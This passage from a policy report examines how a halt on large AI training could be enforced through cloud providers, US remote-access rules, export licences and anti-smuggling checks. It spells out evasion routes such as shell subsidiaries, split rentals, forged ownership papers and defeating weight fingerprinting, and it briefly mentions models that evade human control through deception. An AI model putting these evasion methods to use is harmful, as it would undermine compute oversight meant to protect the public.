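| Payment | Which account the money comes from | Who supplied the money |
| Login addresses | Where users seem to be | Where they are, if they use a virtual private network |
| Number of chips and hours of use | The most computing the customer can have done | How much went into one model |
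| Power use | Whether the chips are working steadily, as in a long training run | Whether the work is AI or a scientific simulation |
| Network traffic | Whether thousands of chips are working on one task | What the finished model will be able to do |

The number of chips a customer rents and how long it rents them are the most useful signs for enforcing a halt, because the customer cannot hide them from the provider, which bills for both. Together with the chips' speed, they limit how much computation any training run on those chips could use. If that limit is below the halt's threshold, the provider has little reason to investigate further.

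Power and network patterns can help show whether a larger customer is training a model or serving users. In a typical training run, thousands of chips work at a nearly constant rate for weeks and repeatedly exchange results with each other. A chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' activity, and its chips work in smaller groups. But newer training methods have a model generate large numbers of answers and learn from the best ones, so part of the work resembles serving users. A customer could also disguise a training run by running other jobs at the same time.

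A provider sees only what happens on its own machines, so it may not know that a customer began training elsewhere or is using several providers at once. Tan warns that a developer could divide its work among several clusters to hide the total. A halt with a capability threshold would be even harder to enforce through providers, because they can't tell how capable a model is from its power use or the customer's bill.

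### A Singapore subsidiary rents 5,000 chips in Virginia

Suppose a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore rents 5,000 B200s through a local reseller, which has an account with an American cloud provider in Virginia. The subsidiary is a real company with its own office and bank account.

| Check | Status in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence for the chips | In force | Not needed, because the chips stay in Virginia |
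| Licence for large rentals to Chinese companies | In force | Not needed, because the data centre is in the United States |
| Weapons and military-intelligence controls | In force | Stop the rental only if the provider knows of such a use |
| Identity check by the reseller | Proposed | Confirms that the customer is a real foreign company |
| Check on beneficial owners | Proposed | May miss the Chinese parent |
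| Report on AI training | Proposed | May alert Commerce, but does not stop the run |
| Licence for remote access | In a Senate bill | Could stop the rental |

Today a company can rent computing power from an American provider through a subsidiary that contracts with a reseller. The provider may know only the reseller. Even if the parent company were on the Entity List, the listing would not block the rental, because it restricts exports and renting computing power is not an export.

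Under the 2024 proposal, a reseller would have to identify its customers, but a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could pass the check without lying. This is because the proposal defines beneficial owners as individuals, not parent companies. If a Chinese founder owns 40% of the group, the form should list the founder. If the parent has thousands of shareholders and none owns 25%, the form might list only a director in Singapore who has substantial control. BIS could fix this by asking where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, as it already does under its chip rules.

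If the subsidiary lied, the reseller would have to catch the lie, but the reseller earns money only if the rental goes ahead. The American provider could check payments and logins, but these may lead only to the reseller's bank and a virtual private network. The provider would still see 5,000 chips running steadily, which is reason enough to ask who is using them. A shell company makes the real customer harder to identify, as it does when smugglers buy chips.

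The training report might come late or not at all. The 5,000 B200s have the computing power of about 11,400 H100s, more than five times that of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3. At 40% utilisation they would need about three and a half years to complete 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so a provider could reasonably conclude that this customer will not cross such a threshold. Ten similar rentals could cross it in about four months if the developer could combine them efficiently, but ten resellers might each see only one of the rentals.

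### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to refuse rentals. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act, the main law behind the chip controls, so that BIS could require licences for remote access as it does for exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Act would not itself ban any rental, because BIS would first have to write the licensing rules. Tan expects such rules to make providers verify that their customers are either unrestricted or licensed, so that an identity check could lead to a refusal.

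The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is narrower than the House bill in two ways that matter for a halt. The House bill covers access by any foreign person, according to the official summary on Congress Docket's *H.R. 2683 Remote Access Security Act*. It applies where the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* quotes the test).

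| | House version | Senate version | What a halt would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Any foreign developer |
| Services covered | Remote access generally, apparently including finished software | IaaS only | Any service that can train a large model |
| Test of risk | Use could pose a serious risk | Use has demonstrated a serious risk | Training above the threshold |

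The Senate version would cover the Singapore subsidiary, since it includes any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, but it would leave out Mistral and the Institute of Foundation Models. Its examples of serious risk include training a model that evades human control through deception, which is close to a common reason for wanting a halt. However, officials would have to determine that the use of the chips had already demonstrated the risk, while a halt is meant to prevent the training.

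IAPS also objects that the Senate version would cover only IaaS. Developers can also train on managed platforms, where the provider runs more of the software, and IAPS recommends adding these. The House version appears to go further and cover access to finished AI models. A halt could use that coverage against distillation.

The Senate version may also miss customers who connect from inside the United States. Senator McCormick's office (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company renting chips in an overseas data centre. The bill's definition of remote access also covers chips in Virginia, but only if the customer connects from outside the United States. If the Singapore subsidiary sent its engineers to work from an office in California, the rental might not count as remote access.

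The Senate referred its version to the Banking Committee in December 2025, and the bill seems to have stalled there. In February, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged senators to prioritise it. It was still pending in late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it. In July, three chip bills were set to join the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026) from Senator Banks's office, but the Remote Access Security Act was not among them. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again with a new bill.

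A halt law could close the American gap without this bill. Congress could ban all developers, not only American ones, from training above the threshold on chips in the United States. Neither the Singapore subsidiary nor Mistral could then legally take part in such a run in Virginia. Providers would mainly need to measure how much computing each customer used, which they already do for billing. They would still have to identify customers so that each developer's rentals could be added up across the country. A federal office would probably have to do this, because providers cannot see each other's accounts.

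## Licensing rented computing power in foreign data centres

An American cloud provider can still rent any number of Nvidia chips in Virginia to a Chinese company. Since 19 November 2026, it has needed a US licence to do the same in Malaysia if the deal involves more than about 760 H100s or the equivalent in other chips. The remote access rule introduced this requirement by adding section 744.24 to the EAR. BIS wrote the rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they may not buy, so it does not affect most other foreign developers.

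### Training in Johor and Batam

Chinese companies rented computing power abroad because the controls seemed to depend on who received a chip, not on who used it. In its May guidance, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. But a Malaysian or American operator could install the same chips in Malaysia without a licence and rent them to Alibaba or ByteDance.

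Companies were already renting computing power in foreign data centres on a large scale in January 2025, when Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis described the practice in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. He said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. Malaysia was adding about 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

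By ChinaTalk's count, three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas, belong to DayOne. The third, MY06, belongs to Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital. Most of the rest is at Oracle's site on the Indonesian island of Batam.

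Officials could watch four sites fairly easily. But Epoch's count favours big, visible projects, and it could miss a rental of two or three thousand chips in an ordinary data centre. Overseas leasing was also growing. Before the rule, SemiAnalysis expected the largest Chinese cloud companies to double theirs to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, enough to power about 2.8 million H100s.

### What triggers a licence

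Section 744.24 controls rentals by restricting the supply of chips. A supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to ship or transfer them abroad, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives companies from Macau or Country Group D:5 more than a set amount of compute. The data centre can be in any foreign country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule has no exception for centres run by American companies, so it also covers Oracle's site on Batam.

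*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes the test as whether the centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to such companies. On that wording, whether a licence is needed depends on the centre as a whole, not on which tenant will use a particular chip. If an operator in Johor already gave ByteDance access to more than 12 million TPP, Nvidia would need a licence even for chips that the operator meant to rent to a Malaysian bank. Keeping a large Chinese tenant therefore puts the rest of an operator's business at risk, which should make many operators reluctant to do so.

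Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. National Law Review converts the limit into hardware:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low limit. In May 2025, BIS had pointed exporters towards data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 7,000 H100s. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 758 H100s could do this much work in a year:

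758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

3 × 10¹⁷ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

A cluster of 758 H100s would take about 53 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP), but it could still train a respectable model. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which the cluster could supply in about five months.

The limit applies to the number of chips a tenant can use, however long it uses them. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, while one that keeps 700 for three years does not. A halt would limit total operations, so BIS would have to count hours as well as chips.

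### One customer or all of them

If a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese start-ups, each start-up has about 6.3 million TPP and the three together have about 19 million. Whether the supplier needs a licence depends on whether the limit applies to each customer or to all covered customers together.

Law firms have described this differently. WilmerHale adds up the access that all companies covered by the rule receive at a centre. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) likewise refers to compute made available to "covered entities", in the plural. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to compute for "a" company from a restricted country, and advises operators to track the total for each customer group.

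The wording favours counting customers together, because the quoted test is about how much access the data centre provides and sets no separate allowance for each customer. Following Katten's advice would be risky for an operator with several small Chinese tenants. The question hardly matters for frontier training, since one developer alone would far exceed the limit.

Splitting a rental among one operator's sites does not help the tenant, because the rule adds up "linked data centers", which pool their resources and workloads over a physical or digital network. Renting from many unconnected operators might help. On paper, a developer could rent 750 H100s from each of 53 operators and have enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a year. But it would have to coordinate the training over slow internet connections, and BIS could argue that joining the clusters had made them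 linked. Small separate rentals are more useful for experiments, which also use a good deal of a developer's compute. As with rentals inside the United States, enforcing a halt would require somebody to add up each developer's total across operators.

### Subsidiaries, spin-offs and intermediaries

The Singapore subsidiary in the previous section rented 5,000 B200s in Virginia without needing a licence. If it rented the same chips in Johor, the rental would total 180 million TPP, 15 times the limit, and the subsidiary would count as Chinese because its ultimate parent is in China.

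A company could try to escape the licence requirement by moving its headquarters from China to Singapore. BIS anticipated this, and expects a data centre to find out whether people or companies from China own or control a customer, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads this as a broad view of the ultimate parent that considers control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies that Chinese owners control. But the licence test refers to where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a start-up that had really moved to Singapore could argue that it fell outside the requirement, even with its founder still in Hangzhou.

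The control also covers intermediaries. In the preamble (the explanation that BIS publishes with a rule), BIS says that the control extends to a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or provides models to it. Read literally, this means that if Mistral rented a large cluster and supplied its models to a company in Shanghai, the chip supplier might need a licence. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, and Mistral could avoid the problem by giving up its Chinese customers, so the provision would not help much with a halt.

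Section 744.24 keeps the EAR's usual test, which depends on what the supplier knows. It also requires the supplier, such as Nvidia or a server maker, to obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

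A false answer is a bigger problem than no answer. The operator checks the tenant and the supplier checks the operator, but each wants the business of the company it is checking. Convincing forged ownership papers could satisfy both. ChinaTalk cites the allegations against Megaspeed as evidence that capacity already reaches Chinese companies through apparently innocuous intermediaries. To enforce a halt, BIS would have to see operators' billing and usage records itself and inspect the largest sites, as it could have done under the vetting scheme in the diffusion rule.

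### Chips already abroad

An ordinary export licence comes too late for chips that have already arrived. Section 744.24 partly addresses this problem. If a data centre starts giving Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of compute, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, even though no chip has moved. Whoever owns or operates the chips then needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original shipment. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn their customers of this requirement in writing.

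That gives BIS a claim over chips in Johor that it does not have over chips in Hangzhou, but the legal basis may be weak. The Export Control Reform Act covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations. WilmerHale observes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has not passed, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. If a court decided that BIS had exceeded its powers, it would probably strike down the rule on changes of use first, because that rule regulates a service after the export is over. A halt law should settle whether BIS has this authority.

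Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. Many companies thought this covered only chips delivered to that entity. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that the phrase has always included chips for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than 50% of the total compute, and suggests that anyone in violation disclose it voluntarily.

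National Law Review calls this "regulatory prestidigitation", and operators who relied on the older advice have reason to complain. It also gives BIS an immediate threat against a centre that serves mostly one Chinese tenant. But using an old rule with a disputed meaning to enforce a halt would invite lawsuits when officials needed quick compliance.

A data centre that was already providing a "significant" amount of compute to Chinese companies has until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift or define "significant" for this purpose, although the 12 million TPP limit seems to be the intended meaning. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the penalty for missing the deadline as future export restrictions. This is a serious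 threat to an operator that plans to expand, but less serious for one that already has all the chips it wants.

A ninety-day deadline would also leave time for large training runs. If ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents is right, and tenants used all of them for training at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 3.7 × 10²⁷ operations before the deadline, enough for more than seven runs the size of Grok 4. Tenants would do less than this because they need many of the chips to serve users, but even a seventh of that total would be enough for one run. A halt would have to end large training jobs on the day it began and allow extra time only for serving customers.

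BIS would still depend on foreign operators to obey. It can put an operator that refuses on the Entity List, which would cut off its access to new American chips and parts. In May 2025, BIS warned that it could list foreign companies for training certain military models even if they had not violated the EAR, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025). The threat of listing works best while the United States is still willing to sell chips to operators that comply. If a halt ended all chip exports, a data centre in Johor would have much less to lose by keeping its Chinese tenant.

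### The exclusion for recommender systems

Compute used only for a "commercial recommender system" needs no licence. BIS defines such systems as tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. A system that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. The supplier must file a report with BIS naming the customer, the amount of compute and the checks it performed.

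The exclusion could be very large. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk's podcast, warned that reading it broadly would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". DayOne earns 69% of its revenue from what it calls "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. ByteDance needs recommender systems, but it also trains some of China's leading language models and can use the same Nvidia chips for both.

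Verification is the main difficulty. A tenant could start by using the chips for a recommender system and switch some of them to a language model months later. BIS would not learn of the change from the report it received at the start. The data centre operator might notice different network traffic if it checked, but it would have little commercial reason to do so.

Renting chips abroad would help a Chinese developer train models even if it used the rented chips only for the purpose it declared. If ByteDance runs its recommendations on chips in Johor, it can use more of its chips in China for training. The benefit is limited because many chips in China are poor at training, but anyone designing a halt would have to account for it. BIS would do better to require a licence for recommender systems, as for any other use, and restrict each licence to particular chips and a fixed quantity.

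Even the exclusion's current status is uncertain. Katten notes that the preamble appears to contradict the rule by saying that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. BIS is taking comments until mid-January 2027 and could correct this.

### Licences without stated criteria

BIS will review each application under section 744.24 case by case, with no stated factors to guide it, as ChinaTalk points out. Oddly, BIS would presume that it should refuse if Alibaba applied to install its own B200s in Johor, but would have no such presumption if a Malaysian operator applied to rent Alibaba the same chips.

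BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year. That is few enough for officials to examine each one properly, and also for a president or a large company to take an interest in each. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule. BIS now has to decide the licence applications, and its approvals of chip sales earlier in the year give a Chinese company some reason to hope for a licence.

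Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before the rule appeared, and ChinaTalk reports that Trump successfully pressed the board to reinstate him a week after the rule came out. ChinaTalk strongly supports the rule but is now unsure whether Commerce will enforce it.

For a halt, BIS would need to apply a presumption of denial to any rental large enough to train a model above the threshold. It could still approve rentals for serving existing models, but each licence should limit how many chips the tenant may use and require the operator to report how the tenant uses them. Otherwise, the tenant could use the same chips to train a new model.

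### Early reactions

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timetable for training Tencent's next models. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* also reports that Alibaba warned the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. Both companies spoke within days of the announcement, before they could know which licences BIS would grant. Still, their warnings suggest that they did not expect to evade the rule easily, since a listed company has little reason to alarm its investors needlessly.

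Lau added that Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips in the long run. The Chinese government called the rule "economic coercion".

In early November, before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. Even if these were only H100s, they could have completed a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. Private pressure worked on Oracle, which has many other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, but it may not work as well on the companies that own the three big Johor sites.

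Malaysia was also tightening its supervision. The week before the rule, its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia shared these figures, they would help BIS check whether an operator had reported all its chips, but they would not show who was renting the chips or for what purpose. Malaysia also has a large industry to protect, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and stricter chip licensing against governments that tolerate evasion.

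Some tenants may move to American data centres, which section 744.24 does not cover because the EAR define a transfer as a change within a foreign country. ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this gap.

### Covering developers outside Country Group D:5

The simplest way to extend the rule to Mistral would be to apply it regardless of where a customer has its headquarters. But the 12 million TPP limit would then require licences for universities, banks and drug companies worldwide. For developers outside China, BIS could set a higher limit based on the halt's own threshold. The 210 million TPP worked out earlier for a national quota would exempt nearly all ordinary customers.

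BIS would also have to cover companies that use their own chips. Section 744.24 applies to data centres that provide access to customers, so a developer could avoid a rule on rentals by owning the data centre. This matters less for Chinese companies, which already need a licence to buy the chips. Mistral does not need a licence, so it would have a strong incentive to buy chips instead of renting them.

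The United Arab Emirates would be easier to include. Holland & Knight reports that advanced chips for the country need a licence unless every company in the transaction is on a preapproved list. BIS could make a ban on training above the threshold a condition of staying on the list.

In France, BIS would have to claim that a change of use is a transfer. It would be telling a French company that it needed American permission to start a training run in France on chips it had bought legally before the halt. That is much more intrusive than refusing a new shipment, and the French government could tell its companies to ignore it.

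## Detecting and stopping chip smuggling

Chip controls depend on a chip's intended destination, but a buyer can send the chip elsewhere after it arrives. Smugglers order chips through a company that may legally buy them, often in South-east Asia, and then move them to China without a licence. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about three weeks.

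### How Epoch reached its estimate

Smugglers must divert every chip from a legitimate supply chain and then sell it in China, so Epoch estimated the amount of smuggling at both points.

The supply-side estimate starts with the smuggling cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. That total is reduced because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled up on the assumption that investigators and journalists had found only about a quarter of all smuggling.

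For the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It estimated that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, and that most sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It added roughly a fifth for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

| Method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legitimate supply | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
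| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

At the top of the combined range, most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled.

The biggest unknown in estimating chip smuggling is the share that is detected. The true total is ten times the detected number if that share is 10%, but only 1.25 times if it is 80%. Epoch guessed a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

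Epoch's result is close to ChinaTalk's 452,000, but the two are not independent because both draw on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Trade records are a better check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the big smuggling cases, the gap of about $3 billion would buy 170,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents. A gap this large on one route makes Epoch's lower bound of 290,000 easy to believe, even though customs records can differ for innocent reasons and not every server contains a restricted chip.

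Chinese public records show far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These purchases show that ordinary institutions can get the chips, but they are little help in estimating the total number smuggled.

### What prosecutors have alleged

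Two cases make up about 90% of the compute on Epoch's list. One concerns Megaspeed, which prosecutors have not charged. The other is the US indictment of several employees of the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent most of the servers on to China. The indictment gives a figure for shipments to China only for April and May 2025, when they allegedly totaled $510 million.

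| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status in Epoch's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees, US | About 80,000 | 141,000 | Indictment |
| Hao Global, US | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions, US | About 1,600 | 1,600 | Allegation |
| Janford Realtor, US | 400 | 126 | Allegation |
| Two cases in Singapore | About 15,600 | 15,600 | Allegation |

The two Singapore cases involve $390 million of servers, which matches the value that CNAS (2025) gives for the arrest of three people there.

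Epoch notes a plea deal in only one case, Hao Global, whose chips make up less than 0.3% of the estimated total. Criminal cases punish smugglers and reveal their methods, but they come too late to keep the chips out of China. BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the alleged front company long before the indictment became public. A halt would depend far more on shipment holds like this one than on convictions.

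### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Will DePue and his research group, UnemploymentLabs, looked for evidence in the models themselves. Before training begins, software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers. It calculates them from a starting value (a seed) and divides the work among the chip's processor cores, so the pattern depends on how many cores the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132 cores. Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

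Training leaves a few of the random numbers a model starts with almost unchanged. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout to find one that reproduced them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For one DeepSeek model, a Blackwell B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers he tested, and an H100 could not reproduce them (Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report). The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

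This is good evidence that the developers used Blackwell chips, but weak evidence of smuggling. The researchers say in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) that their findings "do not establish where the chips were located". Chinese companies could apparently rent Blackwells abroad legally at the time. The match also identifies only the chip that produced the starting numbers, and a developer could then have trained the model on other hardware.

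The Decoder reported that a senior US official told Reuters early in 2026 that DeepSeek's Blackwells were believed to be in Inner Mongolia. If so, someone must have smuggled them, but the official did not say how DeepSeek got them. As of mid-November, no outside group had repeated all of DePue's tests on physical chips. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he has not named them.

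The method could help BIS decide whom to investigate. But it works only on models with published weights, and only after training is over. Now that DePue has explained it, a developer can probably defeat it by generating the starting numbers on an older chip.

### Megaspeed and the delay in acting

Megaspeed began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch quotes, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000, mostly Blackwells, would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. If one developer got them all, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four and a half months.

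Nobody has shown that Megaspeed's chips went to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. ChinaTalk puts Megaspeed's reported purchases higher, at $7.5 billion or more.

The government took about two years to act publicly:

- **2024.** US authorities opened an investigation.
- **May 2025.** Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026)).
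- **June 2025.** Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list after the company blocked some inspections.
- **November 2025.** Jensen Huang said publicly that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China (Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).
- **November 2026.** Reports of Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspect of spying for China, drew attention to the case. On the 17th the Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement on their investigation, and on the 23rd Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List.

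Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. He also questioned whether Nvidia had known its client. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce had added no company to the list since October 2025. Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case.

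Investigators can have good reason to delay a listing, since it warns the suspect. But Megaspeed already knew that Nvidia had stopped selling to it, so secrecy is a poor explanation for most of the 17 months that followed. During that time, only Nvidia's own list cut off direct sales. That list could not bind other suppliers, and Nvidia could have reversed it at any time.

The listing also covered a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denied diverting any restricted chips (Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). Chris McGuire, a former White House export control official, doubts that the listings will do much. Commerce left out a designation that would have extended the listings to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that the foreign direct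 product rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that BIS will now refuse licences for the listed companies by default. That seems right for advanced chips, but the gap for slower ones would matter more in a halt, because a developer can compensate for lower speed by using more chips.

Malaysia plans to tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. That could do more than the US listing to stop the companies from using chips they already have.

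As of early December, prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). He blamed a long supply chain in which the smuggler might be a customer's customer's customer.

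Part of that chain is in the United States. ChinaTalk cites a New York Times investigation that reported that Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur, had sent more than $5 billion of US technology to data centres. Press reports also name Aivres as a supplier to Megaspeed. The shipments may have been legal, but they show how a company with a Chinese parent can buy chips inside the United States, where it needs no export licence, and then sell them abroad as an American company.

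### Licences for five countries

Until November 2026, a local company in Malaysia could usually import advanced chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for such imports into Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which BIS considers to have a high risk of diversion. A licence is also required to pass the chips on to another buyer in the same country.

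Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States do not need the licence if the exporter files monthly reports, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The exemption lets Microsoft equip a data centre in Johor without waiting for BIS to approve a licence. It also gives smugglers a reason to set up a company in Delaware or recruit someone inside a legitimate American company. The monthly reports show what the exporter shipped, but not whether the chips are still where they were delivered a month later.

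Smugglers can also move to a sixth country. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, which is much quicker than passing a law. But officials first have to notice the new route, and in Malaysia the trade gap had been growing for up to two years before Epoch published it. A worldwide licence requirement, with quick approval for small orders, would spare BIS from guessing where smugglers will go next.

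Under a halt, the exemption would have to end or become much narrower, because some of the idle American-owned chips would be in South-east Asia. BIS would need to know about every sale of used chips as well as every new shipment.

### Checking data centres in person

Inspectors can count chips at a site and compare the serial numbers with export records. A large site might hold 10,000 servers, and checking all of them at two minutes each would take one inspector about eight weeks. A random sample is much faster. If a tenth of the servers are missing, an inspector who asks to see 30 chosen at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one gap:

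1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If only one in a hundred servers is missing, inspectors need to check about 300 to reach the same confidence, or ten hours' work. So even a small agency could check the biggest sites, provided its inspectors can get in without warning and choose the servers themselves. But BIS has few officers abroad and needs the host government's cooperation. It is also slow at its existing work. According to ChinaTalk, BIS's licence processing times have risen steeply in recent years.

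Sellers also make checks, with mixed results. Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. In another case, a broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. An inspector who checks that a server works may not ask who owns it or whether it is in the right country.

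### Locating a chip by signal delay

Chips could also report where they are. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

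If a server in Singapore receives the answer in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, a range that includes Johor but not China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds, and in practice more, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre. The operator can delay the answer to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look nearer.

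Location verification can fail if smugglers extract a chip's secret key, because a device in Singapore can then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Smugglers can also disconnect the chip, so the rules must treat a missing response as a reason to investigate. A slow network may make an honest operator look suspicious unless a trusted server is nearby. Verifying a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is renting it.

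The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether exported chips have gone to prohibited destinations. Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, that they could build this kind of tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's own trade association had called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

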